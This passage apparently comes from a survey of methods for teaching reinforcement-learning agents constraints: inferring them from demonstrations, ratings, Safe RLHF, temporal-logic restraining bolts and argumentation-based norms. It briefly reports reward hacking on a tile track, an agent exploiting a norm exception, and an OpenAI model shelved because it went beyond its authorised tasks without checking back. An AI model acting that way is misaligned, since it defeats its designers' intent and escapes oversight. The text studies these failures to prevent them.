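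The simplest test is a track with golden tiles, where the agent earns a reward of 3 each time it drives onto one. The designer wants the agent to go round the track, but an agent without constraints earns more by stepping back and forth on a single tile. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. The other tests use two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn reward for the distance they cover. Moving backwards is easier for them, but the hidden constraint forbids them to go back past a certain point.

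In all three tests, the agents reached the expert's level of performance, as did an agent trained with GAIL-Constraint, a baseline that adapts a popular method for imitating experts. The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, one with a different body and task and the other an Ant with two disabled legs. Both robots performed at the expert's level with the constraint from inverse constrained reinforcement learning. With the constraints from GAIL-Constraint and from a simple classifier, they committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. The baselines had evidently forbidden far too much, but with GAIL-Constraint this didn't show while the robot only had to repeat the expert's task.

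These results are encouraging, but the constraint was an easy one, a single limit on one coordinate. For the robot with a different body, the researchers also retrained the classifier on position alone, because the rest of Ant's state has no counterpart in the other robot. In doing so, they specified that the constraint concerned location and not, say, the angle of a joint. The equivalent in a film recommender would be specifying that the parent's rule depends only on genre.

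### Learned penalties

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, treat soft constraints as deductions from the reward. Their method, MESC-IRL, starts with the known reward and estimates the penalty to subtract. The penalty is a weighted sum of features, and their nine-by-nine grid has 92 features: 81 cells, eight moves and three colours, one of which is "no colour". The algorithm compares how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often the current model predicts it. If the model predicts more visits to blue cells than the demonstrators made, the algorithm raises the penalty for blue, and if it predicts fewer, the algorithm lowers it.

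Because the penalty is a matter of degree, an occasional violation no longer rules out a constraint. The method can therefore also handle accidental violations. In most of Glazier and colleagues' experiments, one move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction, so even careful demonstrators sometimes end up in a forbidden cell.

To compare their results with those of Scobee and Sastry, the researchers converted each penalty into a probability that the feature is forbidden, using σ, a measure of how much rewards vary in the original and learned models. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and 1.4σ gives 0.6. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so these numbers are better read as scores than as probabilities. When the researchers counted everything above 0.6 as forbidden, MESC-IRL did about as well as the earlier method on Scobee and Sastry's own grid with hard constraints.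 On random grids with soft constraints, it almost never inferred constraints that did not exist, even with few demonstrations.

Glazier and colleagues did not count missed constraints. They argue that the count would be misleading because demonstrations cannot reveal a forbidden cell in a corner that no sensible path goes near. Leaving it out is reasonable when the aim is to explain the demonstrations, but an agent that later pursues other goals may enter that corner and violate the missed constraint.

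The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the method can learn fine trade-offs between soft constraints and other goals, such as when a driver considers an emergency serious enough to break the speed limit. Violating a constraint carries a penalty of 50 and each horizontal or vertical move carries a penalty of 4, so avoiding a violation is worth a detour of up to 12 such moves. On a grid nine cells wide, demonstrators will rarely choose to violate a constraint, and most violations will be accidents.

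In a final test, the researchers applied the learned penalties to new grids with different layouts. Across 50 such grids, the agent that started with the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that started without them. It also had twice as many demonstrations, 50 from the old grid and 50 from the new one, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage.

### Learned budgets

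*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* learns a cost function, separate from the reward, whose expected total must stay within a budget. The designer fixes the budget in advance. This doesn't restrict which constraints can be learned, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged.

Like inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm alternates between finding a policy and adjusting a constraint. It finds the policy with the highest reward within the budget and adds it to a collection. Then it adjusts the cost function to maximize the cost of the lowest-cost policy in the collection while keeping the expert within the budget. Policies that earn more than the expert thus exceed the budget one after another. In theory, the algorithm ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert if only one policy earns the expert's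 reward. The practical version raises the collection's average cost instead of its minimum cost, which is easier to compute but gives up this guarantee.

The researchers compared their algorithm with inverse constrained reinforcement learning and GAIL-Constraint on two grids and on two versions of CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must balance a pole. The table shows the mean squared error of the learned constraint, averaged over five runs.

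| Task | GAIL-Constraint | Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Learned budget constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, moving right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

If the true constraint takes only the values 0 and 1, a learner that predicted 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25. By that standard, the older methods learned little on several of these tasks. The researchers suggest that inverse constrained reinforcement learning may perform poorly on constraints more complex than those in its original tests, or may need more careful tuning for each task. The second possibility weakens the comparison, because the researchers mostly used the settings from the original paper.

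The new algorithm also imitated the experts' behaviour more closely on average, but its advantage over GAIL-Constraint was negligible on Grid B and small compared with the variation between runs on the first CartPole task. It needs many rounds of training and should in principle take longer than the others.

The researchers also applied the three methods to recordings of German motorway traffic, to learn which combinations of speed and following distance drivers consider unacceptable. The older methods assigned high penalties to more of the situations that drivers got into. This counts against them, but nobody knows the true constraint, so the experiment can show only that a learned constraint is consistent with the recordings.

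### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations cannot distinguish between two constraints that differ only in situations the expert never enters. The convergence result for learned budgets does not resolve this. It shows that the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's because all other behaviour becomes infeasible in the long run, but a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do would also produce this convergence.

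In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain why algorithms tend towards such constraints. Many methods train policies that retain some randomness, so the policy has at least a small chance of reaching every reachable state. The constraint learner looks for differences between the policy and the expert, and it can always find one in a state that the expert never visited. The resulting constraint may not matter as long as the task stays the same, but with a new reward it blocks safe behaviour. For example, a kitchen robot that has only watched someone make toast might learn that it must not touch the sink.

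Kim and colleagues describe a concurrent proposal by Lindner and others that accepts this outcome. It treats everything unseen as unsafe and allows the agent only to mix demonstrated trajectories. With this approach, the learner doesn't need to know the expert's reward, but the agent may perform very poorly on a new task.

Kim and colleagues' own solution is to learn from experts who pursue different tasks under the same constraint. In the kitchen, neither the person making toast nor the one washing up breaks plates, but the second uses the sink, which shows that using it is allowed. Similarly, suppose a parent has the same rules for two children, one of whom dislikes comedies. The parent never picks comedies for that child, which doesn't show whether they are forbidden, but picking them for the other child shows that they are allowed.

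The algorithm trains one policy for each task and looks for a single constraint that every expert satisfies and that penalises the policies as much as possible relative to the experts. The weight of the constraint against the reward can differ between tasks. Kim and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks, the algorithm identified constraints that would be hard to learn from a single task. When they restricted the constraint's form, they recovered the true constraint on some tasks. With flexible neural networks, the agents still matched the experts' safety and performance, but this is a weaker result because an agent can match an expert under the wrong constraint.

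They also prove when demonstrations determine the constraint completely (apart from its scale). The number of experts must equal the number of states times the number of actions, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Each expert must also give up reward because of the constraint. On a nine-by-nine grid with eight moves, this means 648 experts. A few extra tasks will make the learned constraint less overcautious, but they cannot be expected to determine it completely without restrictions on its form.

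Kim and colleagues call recovering the true constraint "a red herring on realistic problems", at least for an agent that will do the same task as the expert. They prove that, with enough training, their single-task algorithm produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. This holds even if the expert is suboptimal and the learned constraint is wrong.

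Another response is to report the uncertainty, as Bayesian methods do by inferring a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint. Six of the 18 main algorithms in Liu and colleagues' survey are designed for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment, so researchers recognise the problem.

All these approaches assume that demonstrators who pass up reward do so because of a constraint. This is doubtful for humans, who may instead be unaware of the better option or acting out of habit. For example, a parent may never choose a film because they have not heard of it, rather than because they disapprove of it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* predicts that, given imperfect experts, its algorithm would infer spurious constraints under which their behaviour is optimal.

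### Constraints or corrected rewards

Given these difficulties, a separate constraint may not be worth learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can instead adjust the known reward until it explains the demonstrations. MESC-IRL already works this way, since its penalty becomes part of the reward.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches mathematically. They note that learning a constraint is complex because it involves three nested optimisation problems. Correcting the reward is simpler, and they prove that it needs fewer samples. However, they find that the corrected reward may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, and that transferring a separate constraint can reduce this problem. Their experiments support both conclusions.

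A corrected reward can fail in a new environment. Suppose that a forbidden shortcut would save an expert 4 units of reward, and the expert never takes it. If the expert always chooses the most rewarding route, any penalty above 4 explains this behaviour. If the learner infers a penalty of 5, the agent will take the shortcut in a new environment where it saves 10, because the saving exceeds the penalty. An agent that has recorded the shortcut as forbidden, with a budget of zero, will still avoid it. Demonstrations without violations show only that the penalty must be large enough for the situations in which the expert acted.

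The same problem arises with several tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that applying inverse reinforcement learning to the combined demonstrations is not enough, and they relate this to how their own method scales the constraint differently for each task. A single corrected reward has to use the same penalty for all tasks.

Correcting the reward is therefore a sensible choice when the agent will face the same rewards and environment as the demonstrator, particularly if demonstrations are scarce. If the rewards may change, a separate constraint is safer, provided that it does not forbid too much. This applies to a film recommender, because new films keep coming out and some will appeal to the child more than any the parent has rejected so far.

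Even a separate constraint may not transfer if actions have different consequences in the new environment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) distinguishes failure states from states where failure has become unavoidable. For a car approaching a wall, the failure is hitting the wall, but a fast car five metres away can no longer brake in time. Careful drivers avoid both kinds of state, so a learner that watches them will forbid both. The combined set is the "backward reachable tube" of the title.

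This makes it easier to find a safe policy, because the constraint rules out dangerous states before it is too late to act. But which states it forbids depends on how well the vehicle brakes. A constraint learned from cars would let a heavy lorry get too close to the wall, while one learned from lorries would keep a car further away than necessary. This problem does not arise in a contextual bandit, because recommending one film never makes a forbidden recommendation unavoidable later. For tasks with several steps, the paper suggests collecting demonstrations under varied conditions, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. With many kinds of cars and lorries, the states that remain forbidden would be closer to the wall itself.

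## Learning constraints from ratings and answers to questions

Demonstrations don't show what is allowed in situations the demonstrator never enters. A teacher who judges the agent's own behaviour can settle such cases. The teacher also doesn't need to be able to do the task, which helps when a robot's body is unlike a human's. But every judgement takes someone's time, so much of the research is about asking fewer questions or learning more from each answer.

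### Choosing the question

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that knows the reward of every option but not which options are allowed. One of its examples is a manufacturer looking for the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookies and run a trial to find out whether customers like them.

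In this model, each option has a list of features x, a reward θ·x with known weights θ, and a constraint value φ·x with unknown weights φ. An option is allowed if its constraint value is at most τ. When the agent asks about an option, it receives that option's constraint value plus noise. It has to find the allowed option with the highest reward in as few questions as possible. It may ask about forbidden options, since the trials take place in a test kitchen or a simulator, but its final choice must be allowed.

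After each batch of answers, the agent calculates a range for every option that very probably contains its constraint value. It then stops considering

- options whose whole range is above the limit, which are almost certainly forbidden,
- options whose whole range is within the limit, which are almost certainly allowed, and
- options with less reward than one that is almost certainly allowed.

It chooses the next questions to narrow the widest range among the remaining options. When none remain, it picks the option with the highest reward among those it has found to be allowed.

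Suppose a parent has confirmed that a child may watch a certain comedy, which the agent expects the child to rate at four stars. Asking about a documentary with an expected three stars is pointless, because the agent would choose the comedy either way, but asking about a thriller with an expected four and a half stars could change the choice. A real recommender avoids fewer questions this way, because it needs a steady supply of films and would have to find out whether many of them are allowed, not just the best one.

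The number of questions the agent needs to ask depends mainly on how close the options are to the limit. In the worst case, it is on the order of d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the distance between the limit and the closest option. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the worst-case number.

One of Lindner and colleagues' tests shows how choosing questions well can reduce the number needed. A version with ten features has eleven options, one just inside the limit and one just outside it. The other nine are clearly allowed but bring less reward. An agent that asks about all options equally often uses only two in eleven questions on the pair near the limit, so it needs about five and a half times as many questions as an agent that asks only about that pair. This ratio grows as irrelevant features are added. With Lindner and colleagues' rule, the number of questions did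 not grow with the added features, and it stayed close to that of an ideal agent that chooses its questions using the true constraint.

They also applied the rule to a simulated car, where the agent had to choose among ready-made driving policies. The reward was for keeping to a target speed, and the constraint combined rules such as staying in lane and not getting too close to other cars. A program gave yes-or-no answers in place of a human. Among the methods that guarantee a correct result with high probability, this one needed the fewest questions, though still about 100,000. The researchers reduced the number to about 1,000 by using much narrower ranges than the theory prescribes, which meant accepting weaker evidence. As long as the ranges were not too narrow, the agent still found the right policy in every run, though without a guarantee.

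These numbers are large partly because the simulated answers are random, with the chance of a "yes" depending on the constraint value. With a 5% error rate, it takes about a thousand answers to distinguish an option that gets a "yes" 50% of the time from one that gets it 55% of the time. Random answers are a reasonable model of cookie customers, who differ in taste. But a parent will usually give the same answer about the same film, so asking again would add little, and the number of questions a parent would need to answer could be very different.

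Lindner and colleagues also tested an agent that asks only about options it already knows to be allowed. This caution during teaching had a drawback, as it did in the film experiment. The agent needed many more questions than their method on a simple problem with one feature, and it got stuck on their other problems.

The driving test also supports keeping the constraint separate from the reward. When the researchers turned the constraint into a penalty, each of three traffic scenarios needed a different penalty coefficient. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to drive between them to keep up its speed, while the car with the constraint stopped.

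### One label for a whole episode

In tasks with many steps, the agent needs to know which steps were unsafe, but labelling every step is laborious. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) let the evaluator watch a whole episode and then label it, or each segment of it, as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The reward is known, as in the driving test, and the algorithm must infer a cost of 0 or 1 for each step.

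If step t is safe with probability p_t, a segment of k steps is safe with probability

p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k.

The product of the step probabilities is close to zero for a long segment, even when every step is almost certainly safe. For 500 steps that are each safe with a probability of 0.99, it is about 0.007. Learning the step probabilities by maximizing the likelihood of the evaluator's labels therefore fails for long segments, and Chirra and colleagues found that training this way was unstable.

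They instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. Unsafe steps always get the right label, because any segment that contains one is unsafe. Safe steps get a mixture of labels. With enough data, the classifier's estimated probability that a step is safe approaches the proportion of its appearances that were in safe segments. If this proportion is below one half, the algorithm gives the step a cost of 1.

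Some safe steps therefore look unsafe. Suppose the evaluator labels whole episodes and the agent always starts in the same position. The estimate for that position is then the share of episodes that were safe. If 60% of the episodes so far were unsafe, the algorithm will treat the safe starting position as unsafe. The error disappears once safe episodes make up more than half of the data.

Errors of this kind always overstate the cost, so an agent that keeps the learned cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and cover every situation. Overstating the cost may make the agent too cautious. Shorter segments reduce the error, but only labeling every step separately is sure to remove it.

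To reduce labelling, the algorithm shows the evaluator only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts a state as unfamiliar if its code has not appeared in any labelled episode. The agent encounters fewer new states as training goes on, so the algorithm requests fewer labels without needing a preset schedule. In one comparison, this method led to better results with about 1,950 episodes than choosing episodes at random or by the classifier's uncertainty did with a budget of 2,000.

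The table shows results for five of the 11 benchmark tasks. The rewards for a known cost come from the best of several runs, while those for a learned cost are averages over six runs, so the comparison somewhat favors the known cost.

| Task and constraint | One label for each | Episodes labelled | Reward, cost known | Reward, cost learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | episode | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 |
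| HalfCheetah, speed limit | episode | 4,113 | 2,787 | 2,113 |
| Car Circle, boundary | episode | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Point Goal, obstacles | step | 7,892 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| Point Push, obstacles | step | 6,409 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

The agents with a learned cost violated the constraint in at most 0.54% of steps in the first three tasks, which allow no violations, and stayed within the budget in the other two. Their loss of reward varied widely. Chirra and colleagues attribute the loss in Car Circle to overstated costs. Raising the budget to compensate increased the reward there, but raising it too far removes the safety guarantee.

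Chirra and colleagues present labels for whole episodes as the main advance, but they used such labels in only seven of their 14 tasks (the benchmarks and three driving scenarios). In the rest, the evaluator labelled every step. Point Goal has 1,000 steps per episode, so it took about 7.9 million labels. A program with access to the true cost supplied them. Human evaluators could not label on that scale and would make mistakes. The method has not yet been shown to work with them, and Chirra and colleagues recommend testing it with people.

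### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Language models also learn from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters give only an overall preference, they have to weigh usefulness against harm themselves, and the reward model learns whatever trade-off they make.

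In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one of their examples, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal that mentions the legal risks, and the other is more complete and better organised. Raters should mark the second as more helpful and the first as less harmful. They also label each answer as harmful or harmless, using a list of 14 categories such as hate speech and privacy violations.

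A reward model R learns from the judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model C from the judgements of harm. Both use the logistic function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. The loss for the reward model is the average over all pairs of

−ln f(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful)).

If the model scores the more helpful answer 2 points higher than the other, it gives that preference a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss, which moves the scores towards the raters' ranking.

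The loss for the cost model has an additional part:

−ln f(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln f(s₁·C(more harmful)) − ln f(s₂·C(less harmful)).

Here s₁ and s₂ are +1 if the rater labelled the corresponding answer harmful and −1 if harmless. The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change it. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which is needed to set a limit on cost. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a simple harm classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less.

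The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight of the cost during training. The researchers would have preferred a limit on each answer, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. With a limit of zero on the average, one answer with a cost of 4 is acceptable if four others have a cost of −1. The researchers used a limit of zero in the first round of training and a stricter one of −3 in the next two.

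They started from Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In each round, they generated answers, collected judgements from a team of 70 raters, trained the reward and cost models, and trained the language model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that made the latest model misbehave (red-teaming) and added them to the data.

On the researchers' own test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators rated the final model above Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means they would prefer its answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and about 80% of the time for harmlessness.

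Further training of any kind might have produced these gains, so Dai and colleagues had raters judge the first round's answers again, this time with a single overall preference, and trained a model on the result. It became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate judgements. They also tried keeping the two scoring models and combining their scores with a fixed weight. None of the seven weights they tried, between 0.01 and 100, matched the method that adjusts the weight during training. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which involved one small model, so they are limited evidence that separate judgements make current models safer without making them less useful.

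Later work addresses the lack of guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the separate judgements but does not fit a reward model. It proves that its two algorithms converge to the best solution, and it bounds the number of human judgements needed.

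*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires the constraints to hold during training too. Algorithms that learn directly from human judgements, without a reward model, try slightly altered versions of the policy to see which ones people prefer, and all of these versions must satisfy the constraints. This matters if the model is already talking to users while it learns. It matters less if only paid raters see the answers, and Lindner and colleagues' results suggest that the requirement could slow learning.

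The most capable agents still have trouble keeping to limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the model's planned release in September 2026, partly because it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back in internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

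### Where ratings mislead

Raters often disagree. In Dai and colleagues' data, they agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference between two answers. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Even so, two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

Collecting more ratings cancels out careless mistakes but doesn't resolve differences in values. If one parent would allow a thriller and the other would forbid it, averaging their answers makes the film look like a borderline case, though neither parent thinks it is one. To deal with inconsistency, Dai and colleagues checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if 90% of those labels matched their own view. The cost model therefore partly reflects the research team's idea of harm. This at least makes clear who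 decides what is right, a question that Vishwanath and colleagues found had no clear answer in most of the work they reviewed.

Rare violations cause a different problem, because raters seldom see them. If one episode in a thousand contains a violation, a random sample of 2,000 episodes will contain two on average, and there is a 14% chance that it contains none. Choosing unfamiliar episodes helps only if the violations occur in unfamiliar states. Even when a violation appears in the sample, it may be too brief for a single label to pinpoint. In Point Goal, the agent touches obstacles only for moments, so labelling a long segment as unsafe also marks many harmless steps. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments there, the learned cost was far too high and performance dropped significantly, so they labelled every step instead.

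As an agent's behaviour improves, examples of bad behaviour become scarcer. At the final harmful-answer rate of 2.45%, a thousand test prompts would give Dai and colleagues' raters only about 25 harmful answers to label. Red-teaming can find more, but it also produces harder cases. This may be why the cost model's accuracy in telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, when red-teaming began.

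Learned costs are also less reliable in situations that the training data does not cover. Chirra and colleagues found that their classifier was less accurate on unfamiliar episodes. They suggest that a cost that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because the agent will enter the situation and the evaluator will see the mistake. When the cost is too high, the agent stays away, so the evaluator never sees the situation and the mistake remains. This could explain why their agents became too cautious when the algorithm kept only the most recent labels.

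Underestimated costs are corrected only while someone is still labelling. Training steers a language model towards answers with a high reward and a low predicted cost, including harmful answers whose cost is underestimated. Dai and colleagues collected new judgements in each round, which gave raters a chance to catch such answers. After the last round, the language model keeps any harmful behaviour that the cost model missed, just as Balakrishnan and colleagues' recommender keeps its errors about films once the parent stops marking them.

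## Constraints written as rules or in plain language

Some limits are easier to write down than to teach by example. Suppose a parent allows the second film of a series only after the child has seen the first. Marking individual films as allowed or forbidden can't express this rule, because the second film's status depends on what the child has already watched. A person can follow the rule from a written sentence, but a learning agent needs it in a form that changes what the agent observes, what reward it receives or which actions it may take. Researchers have tried three main ways of translating rules into such a form.

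| What people write | Translation | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| A formula about the order of events | A program converts the formula into an automaton | Its current stage in the automaton, and a reward for satisfying the formula |
| Norms with definitions and exceptions | A reasoning program works out which norms apply in the current state | A punishment for each violation, or a list of permitted actions |
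| An ordinary sentence | A neural network interprets the sentence | A cost, or a description of forbidden states |

### Temporal logic and restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that an outside authority attaches to a learning agent. The program is named after the *Star Wars* device that keeps a droid within the behaviour its owner wants. The bolt has its own sensors, so its rules can refer to things that the agent doesn't perceive. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can detect where people are, but not who they are or what they have already received. The bolt requires that everyone get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol.

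The authority writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the language has operators such as "eventually" and "until". The formula "not B until A" is true if A happens at some point and B does not happen before it. A program can convert any such formula into a finite automaton, a set of stages with instructions for moving between them as events occur. Some stages are accepting, and when the automaton is in one of them, the events so far satisfy the formula.

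One of the researchers' rules is for Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. With only three columns, and with A, B and C meaning that the first, second and third column is empty, we can write this as

(not B until A) and (not C until B) and (eventually C).

The automaton for this formula has five stages. It starts at stage 0 and moves as follows when a column becomes empty.

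| Current stage | First column empty | Second column empty | Third column empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go to 1 | Go to failure | Go to failure |
| 1 | – | Go to 2 | Go to failure |
| 2 | – | – | Go to 3 (accepting) |

Suppose the ball first knocks out all but one of the bricks in the second column. The automaton stays at stage 0, because that column isn't empty yet. When the first column becomes empty, the automaton moves to stage 1, and when the second does, it moves to stage 2. If the second column had become empty first, the automaton would have moved to the failure stage, which it can't leave.

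The agent observes only the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt adds the current stage to this. Without it, the agent could not tell whether to aim for the first column or the third. At each step, the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus for every rule whose automaton is in an accepting stage. A prohibition is satisfied at every step until the agent breaks it, so its formula can include a marker for the end of the game so that the bolt gives the bonus only once.

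De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy for an agent that sees only its own observations and the stages. However, one step of the proof assumes that the bolt's hidden features would not help the agent predict what happens next, which is not true in general. For example, the robot can learn by trial and error where not to deliver alcohol if the same guests stand in the same places at every party, but it has no way of knowing whom to refuse if the minors could be standing anywhere.

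In simulations, two Breakout agents with the same bolt learned to clear the columns in order, although one could also shoot at the bricks. A simulated robot learned to visit coloured cells in a prescribed order. The researchers chose time limits long enough for the agents to always find a policy that followed the rule. The results therefore show that agents can learn such rules, but not how often they fail or how much reward they give up to follow them.

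A bolt is a soft constraint, so the bonus has to be large enough, compared with the agent's other rewards, for the agent to follow the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to find the right size. The agent also breaks the rule many times while learning, but they assume it trains in a simulator, where this is acceptable. Long formulas are also difficult because the number of stages can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

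### Norms with exceptions

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, argues that temporal logic works well for straightforward safety constraints but less well for legal and ethical norms, which often depend on definitions and exceptions. In Neufeld's example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe to do so. People understand that turning right is a way of proceeding, and that "safe" rules out a collision. A program needs to have this spelled out:

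- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- At a red light, proceeding is normally forbidden.
- At a red light, turning right is permitted if it is safe.
- Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

Neufeld writes such norms in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion that normally holds can give way to an exception. For example, a car is prohibited from driving through a red light but permitted to turn right if the turn is safe. If the car turns right and the nearest object is three metres away, the permission blocks the prohibition, so the car has done nothing wrong. If a cyclist is 80 centimetres away, the turn counts as unsafe and the prohibition stands. It also stands if the car drives straight on, however clear the road is.

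A program called a normative supervisor applies these norms while the agent learns. At each step, it translates the current state into a list of facts and passes them to a theorem prover along with the norms. If the prover can derive that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a punishment. The supervisor only has to recognise which facts hold in a state, not predict the effects of actions. The prover's running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

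Neufeld tested the method on a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earns points. Earlier research had forbidden Pac-Man to eat them. Neufeld instead gave the agent a duty to be benevolent, along with norms that define benevolence. The agent learned the same behaviour as under the ban, with two ways of combining the norms with the score. Neufeld also reports that the size of the punishment made no difference. For an agent that adds up weighted rewards, this can be true only if the weight is chosen to suit the punishment, because only the product of the two affects the agent's decisions.

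### Stakeholders who disagree

A supervisor of this kind needs a single set of norms that settles every conflict in advance. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), proposes π-NoCCHIO, a system in which several parties contribute their own reasons for and against applying a norm. An "avatar" represents each party, such as a taxi company or the police, and contains the arguments that party considers relevant and a list of which arguments defeat which.

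Consider the norm that vehicles must not stop on the road. The taxi company argues that the norm should not apply to taxis, because they need to pick up passengers. The police argue that this exception should not apply if there is a parking space nearby. When a taxi stops on the road, the system judges it in four steps:

1. It turns the state into facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "parking within 40 metres".
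2. It selects the arguments that these facts support.
3. It accepts every argument that no other argument attacks and rejects the arguments that those attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has rejected, and continues until nothing changes.
4. It returns −1 if it has accepted the norm and the agent has not complied, and 0 otherwise.

If there is parking nearby, nothing attacks the police's argument, so the system accepts it and rejects the taxi company's exception. The norm then applies, and the taxi has violated it. If there is no parking nearby, the exception holds and the taxi may stop. When two arguments attack each other, the system uses a ranking of the parties to choose between them. If the ranking does not settle whether the norm applies, the system treats it as not applying, so the agent is free to act.

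The agent learns to predict the total reward and the total violations that will follow each action. It chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and uses the reward only to break ties. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi would get a reward of 100 for stopping on the road for a passenger, which is forbidden because there is parking nearby. It would get 40, 60 or 80 for continuing at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and the limit is 50. The taxi continues at 50 km/h, which has the highest reward of the actions that break no rule.

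The avatars are needed only during training. Alcaraz suggests removing them before deployment, which keeps the parties' reasoning private, and reconnecting them if an accident has to be investigated.

### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid of roads, pavements and walls. A simulated taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to a building. It must not drive on the pavement, break the speed limit or stop on the road, though the last two norms have exceptions. It can pick up the passenger on the road, or at a parking space for a penalty of 5 points. It earns 100 points for delivering the passenger and loses 1 point per move, or half a point at high speed.

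After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agent had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without them. It lost the other two because an argument against stopping applied only until morning ended, and the agent could not tell exactly when that would be. In a second version, moving without a passenger carried no penalty and picking one up earned extra points. The agent then earned the maximum of 140.5 points without any violations, partly by exploiting an exception, as described below under norm avoidance.

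In a third version, the speed limit sometimes applied even when an exception would normally have lifted it. This simulated a human operator overriding the avatars, and the agent adapted its speed. A fourth version offered a shortcut across the pavement. The standard agent stayed on the road (Alcaraz writes "pavement", apparently by mistake), while an agent allowed one expected violation took the shortcut. It committed one violation and earned more reward, but Alcaraz does not say how much more.

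These results show that an agent can learn norms whose application depends on context. Alcaraz did not train an agent without norms for comparison, so the results do not show how the norms affect the agent's performance on its task. The grid is also small, with three norms and a few arguments, all written by hand.

### Extracting reasons and exceptions from data

Writing the arguments by hand is difficult when a norm has many exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. Alcaraz developed an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts the arguments from records of past decisions. Each record lists the features of a situation and whether someone performed a certain action in it. The user must already know the norm, and the algorithm looks for the circumstances that affect whether people follow it.

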